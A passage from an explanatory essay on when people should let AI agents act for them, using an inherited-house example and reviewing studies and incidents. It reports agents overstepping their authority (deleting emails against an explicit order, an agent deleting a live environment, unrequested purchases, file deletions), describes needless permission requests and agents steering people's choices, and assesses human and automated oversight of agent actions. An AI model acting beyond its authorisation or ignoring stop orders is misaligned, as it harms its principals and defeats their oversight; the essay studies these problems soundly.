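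| Their wishes at the next step only | It is less capable and can still manipulate |
| One set of wishes chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of wishes they might come to have, leaving none worse off than if it did nothing | Often it can only do nothing |

Making an agent short-sighted is a simple way to rule out slow campaigns to change people, because the agent gains nothing from effects that come later. But it may still influence people in ways that work immediately, as clickbait does, and it will ignore the loss of trust that follows.

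The last row is the most useful for an undecided principal. Renovating fails its test, since it is worth −10 to the woman if she comes to want a sale. Mending the roof and getting a valuation pass, because they help her either way. But even an honest surveyor's report might fail, because if it made her more likely to sell, the version of her that would have loved the house would count that as a loss. A rule that forbids accurate information is too strict for an agent whose job is to help somebody decide, so someone has to judge which influences are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort in how people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of legitimate influence.

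### Early work that helps without committing

We can use the earlier payoffs to estimate how much steering would make samples useless. Suppose drawings, comparable listings and a weekend's stay lower the payoff by 1 and settle the woman's mind four times in five. If she always goes on wanting what she settles on, the samples are worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 7.4, against 2 for renovating at once. A wrong decision loses 22 on average, as before, so if the samples mislead her in one in ten of the cases where she settles, their value falls to about 4.8. If they mislead her in just over a fifth of those cases, they are worth no more than renovating at once.

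The agent can therefore begin drafts at once, as long as it prepares more than one. A draft listing for the sale, a sketch of the new kitchen and an estimate of the rent would help her compare her options, especially if the agent took equal care over each and mentioned features she hadn't asked about, including drawbacks. A plain account of a landlord's duties would help with questions that examples can't answer. She would learn more from a weekend in the house or a month with a tenant than from any document, and she could stop afterwards. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) proposes a "building code", a set of guidelines for building preferences soundly. One sensible rule for an agent would be to ask her again a week later, in different words, before acting on her reaction to a sample.

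If she can judge a kitchen only when it is finished, the agent can take her to see a finished one in somebody else's house. A few things can't be sampled, such as how she will feel about the town after ten years, but she wouldn't learn that from building the kitchen early either.

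## Do agents stay within the authority they are given?

Withholding authority, asking first, keeping options open and capping spending all assume that an agent will do no more than its principal allowed. A woman who is still looking at drawings, for example, needs the agent to leave the house standing until she decides.

The earlier payoffs suggest how much depends on that assumption. Suppose she tells the agent to wait a month and has an even chance of deciding in that time, so that waiting is worth 4 if the agent obeys. If it sells instead, she gets −14 on average. If the probability of that is *p*, waiting is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 14*p*, or 4 − 18*p*. Renovating at once is worth 2, so waiting is better only if *p* is below one ninth.

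### Measuring overreach

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its principal had not authorised. The cases come from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents and research papers, and exclude those where the principal or the agent meant harm. For each case, the paper records the instruction, what would count as completing the task, and the unauthorised act. In one, a programmer asks an agent to diagnose an error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the programmer's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

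Zhang and colleagues used language models to turn each case into a simulation with mock services and files. They made 242 variants by changing the setting, the harm at stake or the pressure on the agent, bringing the total to 286 tasks. Nothing in the simulations blocked the forbidden act, and an agent could always finish the job without it. A simulated principal answered questions and refused permission if the agent proposed the forbidden act, but never warned against it unprompted.

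The tests covered GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each with low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents overreached in 1,315 of 6,864 runs, or 19.2 per cent. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Agents also finished the job in 92 per cent of the runs where they overreached, so a test that looked only at results would have counted those runs as successes.

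The risk on an ordinary errand is probably much lower than 19.2 per cent, because every task in the benchmark is based on a situation in which an agent had already gone too far. But Zhang and colleagues looked only for acts they had listed in advance, so an agent that overreached in some other way was counted as staying within its authority. Runs were also limited to five minutes, and an agent looking after a house for a year would have more chances to go wrong.

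Agents that overreach on a particular task tend to do so again when they repeat it. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. In 24.3 per cent of these sets of three runs, the agent overreached at least once. The figure would have been about 47 per cent if every run had carried an independent 19.2 per cent chance of overreach. A trial run on copied files is therefore worthwhile, though the principal can learn little from it about a different job.

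### What pushes agents past their limits

Zhang and colleagues sorted the pressures on agents into fourteen kinds. Five come from the principal's own instructions or settings, and nine come from the agent's surroundings, including two that involve malicious messages. Here are seven of the fourteen, with invented examples about the inherited house.

| Pressure | Example |
|---|---|
| The instruction does not say how far to go | "Deal with it" |
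| An old instruction still seems to apply | She asked for a quick sale in March, then moved in |
| Two of the principal's own permissions conflict | Her account settings allow signing, but her message says to check first |
| Something outside the task sits next to it | While paying the gas bill, the agent finds an unpaid loan |
| The permitted route takes longer | Her signature would take a week, and the agent has a scanned copy |
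| Somebody without authority makes the act sound reasonable | A neighbour says the aunt meant the piano for the school |
| A forged document seems to widen the agent's authority | An emailed power of attorney that she never signed |

An undecided principal is likely to create the first two without meaning to, since she gives vague instructions and then changes her mind.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the pressures in groups. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6 per cent under malicious messages, so protecting an agent from attackers would leave much of the problem in place. The agents were not much more careful when overreach would do direct harm. In 91 other pairs, they overreached in 17.9 per cent of runs when it would do such harm and 20.8 per cent when it would not, a difference that chance could explain. The coding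 agents that Ji and colleagues tested took similarly little notice of possible damage.

The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 per cent) and high reasoning effort (19.1 per cent), but two models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent.

Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overreached in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. This supports asking first, although the tasks that prompt questions may differ from the others in ways that also affect overreach. The benefit could be larger if agents asked earlier, because in 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a question and an overreach, the agent asked only after it had overreached.

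But the benchmark gives every simulated principal a fixed intention. The woman might answer "whatever you think best" when asked about the piano, which would give the agent authority it didn't have before. The benchmark doesn't test whether agents exceed their authority more often when people are still undecided.

### Complaints and rates

*Babysitting AI Agents* examines overreach outside the laboratory, using 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, many of whose members are programmers. A language model searched the posts for accounts of agents mishandling delegated work and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. Five of the paper's 23 failure categories most directly concern instructions, limits or permission.

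| Reported failure | Share of all reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Widening the task without permission | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% |
| Asking when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't show that agents fail to ask three or four times as often as they ask needlessly. They leave out every job that went well and every failure that nobody posted about, and people are more likely to write about a lost database than about an unnecessary question. Suppose users post about one in 50 missed requests for permission and one in 1,000 needless ones. The 276 complaints about missed requests would then represent 13,800 events and the 81 about needless requests would represent 81,000, making needless requests nearly six times as common.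 Nobody knows the true posting rates, so either problem could be the more common one.

The language model also missed about a third of the failures in a sample that two people checked by hand, because the researchers had set it to avoid false alarms.

The survey in *Babysitting AI Agents* confirms that complaints are a poor guide to experience. Each of 73 experienced users read about five categories of failure and said whether each had happened to them. Ranking the categories by experience gave almost no correlation (0.03) with ranking them by complaints on Reddit. Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, so the survey's ranking is rough.

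They also rated the seriousness of each failure from 1 to 5. Needless requests for permission averaged 1.93, while bypassing security controls averaged 4.24. This supports asking first, since people may accept many extra questions to avoid one serious breach. However, these people delegated often, and their rating of one needless question may not reflect how they would feel after fifty of them.

Complaints about ignored instructions, abandoned plans and a few related failures fell from 31 to 21 per cent of all complaints over the eighteen months. Better models may explain the fall, but the share of complaints about agents wasting time and money grew over the same period, which would lower the other shares even if agents disobeyed as often as before.

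### Regretting what one asked for

People can object to an agent's action even when they think it did the work well. *Assistant or Actor?* calls this delegation regret. In its clearest example, OpenClaw wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing the student a draft. On five-point scales, the 20 students' average rating was 3.70 for the email's success and 4.65 for wanting the agent to ask before acting. All 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task.

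The stakes alone do not explain this reaction. The students were much less concerned about approval when the agent checked which version of a graded assignment to submit. They scored that task only 2.40, although the researchers had designed it to have the highest stakes. In that task, the agent gave advice and left the final step to the student.

The study is weaker evidence that people mind unauthorised action more than wrong output. OpenClaw made few serious mistakes, so the students had little wrong output to object to. The email task also had the lowest success score of the five, and everyone did the tasks in the same order.

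Calling the email unauthorised is also difficult because the task was to have the agent draft *and send* it. One student acknowledged ordering the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review, because there might have been something to add or remove. If authority is what the principal has permitted, the agent had authority to send the email, and the student regretted giving it that authority.

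This is a small case of early delegation. The student gave permission to send the email before reading it, and so could not know whether it needed changes. An agent can therefore obey every instruction and still leave its principal feeling that it went too far. A principal who expects this can authorise only the draft and decide later whether to send it, as the woman could with a letter accepting an offer for the house.

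### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Authority can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In 44 of them, permission given for one purpose came to cover other activities.

In December 2025, an Amazon engineer assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. The task was only a repair, but Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that normally required two people to approve a change to a live system. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

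Agents led the work themselves in 28 of those 44 incidents, compared with only 242 of the 695 incidents overall. In the other 16, users took part at each step. This is consistent with the idea that an agent's authority is more likely to expand when it has more discretion, but Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences because the databases contain only failures that became public.

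Agents went beyond the current request far more often in this collection, in 261 incidents. For instance, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator only to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The agent treated finding the eggs as a step towards buying them.

A principal who is still deciding is especially vulnerable to the slower kind of spread, because her purposes change while her permissions stay the same. In October the woman might let the agent pay a plumber from her bank account and deal with the land registry about an error in the deeds. If the agent concludes in March that she wants to sell, both permissions will help it arrange a sale, though she gave neither for that purpose. Tomašev and colleagues propose access that expires with each job, which would make her decide again whether to grant it.

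### The inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected OpenClaw to her main email account after it had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails anyway, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it to stop.

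Yue's goal was slightly unsettled because she had not decided which emails to keep and wanted suggestions before choosing. She gave the agent a clear instruction about its authority, and the agent broke it. People who favour withholding authority recommend Yue's arrangement, but it failed because her instruction was the only safeguard against the agent using the delete command.

The failure happened during compaction, according to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*. Compaction shortens an agent's record of its work when the record grows too long, and it can drop an instruction. If that happened here, the test inbox could have revealed the problem only if it was also large enough to trigger compaction. The fourteen pressures that Zhang and colleagues include have a similar one, in which a large volume of material causes an agent to lose an early detail that defined its limits.

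### The test copy

The details of the second incident depend on one developer's account, in a Reddit post that has since been deleted. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of the developer's working files in 103 seconds.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer using an agent to repair software that analyses old stock-option data. The developer told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a test copy containing 614 special Windows folders that pointed to the live files. When the agent cleared out the test copy, it followed the pointers and deleted live files as well. The deleted files included about 7,300 that were supposed to go.

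The developer had already decided on the goal and stated the limit. The agent broke a clear instruction because it was wrong about which files it was deleting. Giving the developer more time to decide, or having the agent ask about the purpose of the repairs, would not have prevented this mistake.

### The lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He later recovered the files through Dropbox. Claude attributed the deletion to its own carelessness, which doesn't explain what caused the error.

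Baude's goal was settled and narrow. The agent had some discretion over how to change the numbers, but the deletion fell outside it, because no sensible reading of a request to renumber pages includes deleting the syllabus. The report does not mention any order against deleting files, so Baude may not have given one, but few people would think to add it.

### What the incidents imply for early discretion

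None of the three cases is an example of early discretion going wrong. Only Yue was undecided, and she had withheld discretion from the agent. The other two principals knew exactly what they wanted and still lost their files, so critics of early delegation can't fairly use those losses to argue that people should decide what they want first.

The incidents also can't show how often agents overreach. All three became news because the person affected spoke publicly, and an agent that tidies an inbox correctly is rarely reported. All three may involve deletion because it is easy to recognise and describe. If an agent chose the wrong builder for a principal who hadn't decided what she wanted, the case would be less newsworthy, and she might never learn that she would have preferred another.

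The incidents do show that an agent's good record and an explicit instruction can both fail to protect a principal. Ten successful jobs are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of a serious error on each job would still complete ten in a row without error about 60 per cent of the time. The eleventh job may also differ from the first ten in a way that matters, as it did when the test copy contained pointers to live files.

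In a narrow sense, a principal can avoid overreach by giving an agent wider authority, because an agent that may do anything cannot exceed its authority. If Yue had told OpenClaw it could delete any email, it might have deleted the same 200 emails without overreaching. A low rate of overreach is therefore good news only if the principal set the limits where she needed them.

For an undecided principal, forbidding an act differs in practice from making it impossible. If the woman only tells the agent not to sell, *p* depends on how reliably the agent follows instructions. If she uses the kind of technical limit that Desai and Riedl describe, *p* no longer depends on that, and she can give the agent more freedom with the plumbing.

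## Can principals correct an agent that has already started?

Suppose the woman's agent starts the renovation on Monday, and on Thursday she realises that she wants to sell. If she notices what it is doing and stops it while most of the orders can still be cancelled, the mistake might be worth −2 to her instead of −10. Let *n* be the probability that she catches it in time. Renovating at once is then worth

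0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × (2*n* + 10(1 − *n*)) = 2 + 3.2*n*

If she always catches the mistake, starting at once is worth 5.2, and waiting a month is better only if she has more than a 42 per cent chance of deciding in that time. If she never catches it, the threshold stays at 25 per cent. Being able to correct an agent strengthens the case for letting it start early, but only if she makes up her mind before the kitchen is finished and the agent obeys her. OpenClaw did not obey Summer Yue when she told it to stop deleting her email.

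### Watching instead of approving

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised it in late 2025 and early 2026. New users (those with fewer than 50 sessions) let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

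Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced people interrupted about 9 per cent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but experienced users may also be giving the agent harder jobs. The figures also don't show how many of the other 91 per cent of experienced users' turns needed an interruption.

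The study used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 stops by the agent and 500,000 interruptions by people. These were the most common reasons.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
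| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent most often stopped to offer a choice of approaches, which could help an undecided principal because the options may include one she had not thought of. It also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic warns that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

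Only 5 per cent of interruptions were to change the requirements, the reason closest to changing one's mind about the goal. People may change their minds much more often. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user could easily wait for the agent to finish before giving it a new instruction, which would not count as an interruption. The woman could not do the same with a six-week renovation.

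### The dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. To find out whether people would stop a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

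The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have caught 943, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. Testers also became less careful as they saw more prompts, stopping about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

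Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, which it published when announcing that auto mode would become the default on most of its individual and team plans. The announcement promoted auto mode as a way to get more work done and to leave the company's newer models running for hours. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, and might have been more careful with their own files. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the woman would stop a sale of her own house. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is a reason not to send her dozens of routine prompts first.

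The check's false alarms matter too, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent on this test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's staff. The check therefore probably did not achieve its high catch rate by blocking nearly everything.

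Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

### Mistakes that look like success

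*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that were harder to see than a dangerous command, which at least appears in the prompt. In a laboratory experiment by researchers from the National University of Singapore and MIT, 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions.

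Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, but skilled programmers caught more defects than beginners.

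Feedback may have helped. Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in their first three tasks and 51 per cent in the other three, which they started after seeing the results of the first three. A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

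The survey in *Babysitting AI Agents* suggests that serious failures may be especially hard to catch. Participants rated 23 categories of failure by how serious they seemed and how easy they would be to notice, and generally expected the more serious ones to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between the two ratings). They rated both bypassing security controls and taking consequential steps without asking as serious and hard to notice.

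People gave these ratings in response to written scenarios, so the ratings do not measure what people noticed in practice. People may also have rated some failures as more serious because those failures would be hard to notice. Those who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did those who only found it plausible, but anyone who had experienced a failure without noticing it would have said they had not experienced it.

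An undecided principal may also have trouble recognizing that something needs correcting. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could compare the code with a written list of requirements, but the woman has no such list for the house. If the agent installs a well-made kitchen, she may see nothing wrong with it until she decides to sell the house.

### Reviewing a plan instead of an action

Claude Code users rejected only 3 per cent of permission prompts, but Anthropic found that they rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. A permission prompt covers one step, while a plan also shows what the steps are for. The woman might approve a tile order, a new boiler and a second bathroom because each seems sensible, without realising that the agent is preparing the house for holiday lets. If she saw the whole plan, she could object to that purpose before the agent ordered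 anything.

The two percentages could differ even if people read plans no more carefully than individual steps. If they had a 3 per cent chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, and rejected any plan with a step they objected to, they would reject about 39 per cent of 16-step plans. A plan still lets them raise all those objections at once, before the work begins.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers supervise agents in at least four ways: they set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the results. Setting limits and planning can prevent a mistake, whereas reviewing results can only find it afterwards. Developers found the agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Those developers would miss a defect that didn't cause a test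 to fail.

One weakness of plans is that people may adopt the agent's preference while reviewing them. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, describe a randomised trial in which 50 experienced analysts worked with an AI coding agent and then recommended a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin toss decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know its preference had been assigned.

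They chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. When they later justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Both options were defensible, so the trial doesn't show that they chose badly. The woman faces a similar choice when she has reasons both to keep the house and to sell it. If she approves a plan to sell, her approval may reflect the agent's preference more than any preference of her own.

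Approval also helps only if the agent follows the plan. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, 11.5 per cent of the Reddit complaints were about agents that departed from the expected course of work, often from a plan the user had already seen. The woman may therefore need to see the plan again whenever its purpose changes, even if she no longer approves each step.

### What an automated check can decide

The automated check in Claude Code assesses whether an action could do harm and whether the user has authorised it. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" of some code. If the agent tries to delete branches from a shared server, the check should block it, because the deletion is hard to undo and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The check treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

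Authorisation is harder to judge than harm. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed about nine (17 per cent). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. It might, for instance, treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one.

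Even a perfect reading of the user's words would not be enough if she has not yet decided what she wants. Suppose the woman authorises $20,000 of improvements, and the agent must choose between a study for her and a second bathroom for holiday guests. Both are safe, affordable and within her instructions, so there is no reason for the check to block either. A better check would recognise more kinds of harm and misread her less often, but it still could not find a decision in her messages that she has not made. The agent could ask her, but she has no answer yet. The off-switch game's argument for deferring to her assumes that she does.

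The check can still enforce a decision to wait. Anthropic lets users add rules against actions they never want the check to approve, so the woman could forbid a sale until September without knowing what she will want by then. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, which is the kind of review that did badly in the test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, because the check also makes mistakes.

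### Permission rules that users write themselves

Such rules work only if people are willing to make them firm. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

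One group approved or refused each action. Another had an automated reviewer, which let some actions through and sent the rest to the person. The third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
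| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. The difference from the group asked to approve each action was statistically significant, but the difference from the automated reviewer was not after correction for multiple comparisons. The automated reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the participants instead of blocking any itself, and the participants approved 46 per cent of them. Its result therefore depended on human approval, unlike auto mode's 89 per cent.

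Participants' rules left most decisions for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked. They also received 56 requests to allow actions they had said beforehand the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between the other two rules, because it leaves the decision for later. But an undecided principal may want to decide later. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. An action counted as overreach if the day's tasks did not call for it, but someone offered a lounge pass may realise they would like one, in which case the prompt would have helped them discover a goal.

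The experiment does not show why the rule-writing group approved a larger share of requests. That group saw requests only for actions its rules had not settled, although its approval rate was higher for each of the seven actions. The day was simulated, with no real money or messages at stake. Some participants joined the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but excluding them made the gap in approval rates slightly larger.

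Telling the agent "never sell the house before September" would protect the woman more firmly than "ask me before selling", especially if she tends to agree when asked. She could allow cleaning and small repairs without being asked, and have the agent ask only about the few decisions she expects to have a view on when they arise.

### Undoing the work

A principal who notices a mistake and stops the agent still has to undo what it has done. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of actions on its public interface, which other companies use to build agents, were irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer. The estimate comes from Claude's classification of nearly a million individual actions, about half of them in software engineering, where people can often test and review work before releasing it.

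A low rate of irreversible actions can still add up over a long job. If every action had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, about 55 per cent of jobs with 100 actions would include at least one. The true share may be lower, because irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of jobs. The rate also doesn't measure how much each action matters. If an agent made 999 searches and enquiries and then signed a contract to sell the house, only 0.1 per cent of its actions would be irreversible.

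Classifying actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up. The agent might order materials, store the aunt's furniture and turn away a prospective tenant. The woman could reverse each step at little expense on the day it happened, but reversing all of them a month later could be much harder.

Catching mistakes early can therefore matter more than catching them reliably. If she always noticed the unwanted renovation, but only after the builders had removed the old kitchen, stopping might reduce her loss only from 10 to 8, and starting at once would be worth 2.8. If she noticed only half the time, but early enough to limit the loss to 2, starting at once would be worth 3.6. So the agent should do any other useful work before having the old kitchen removed.
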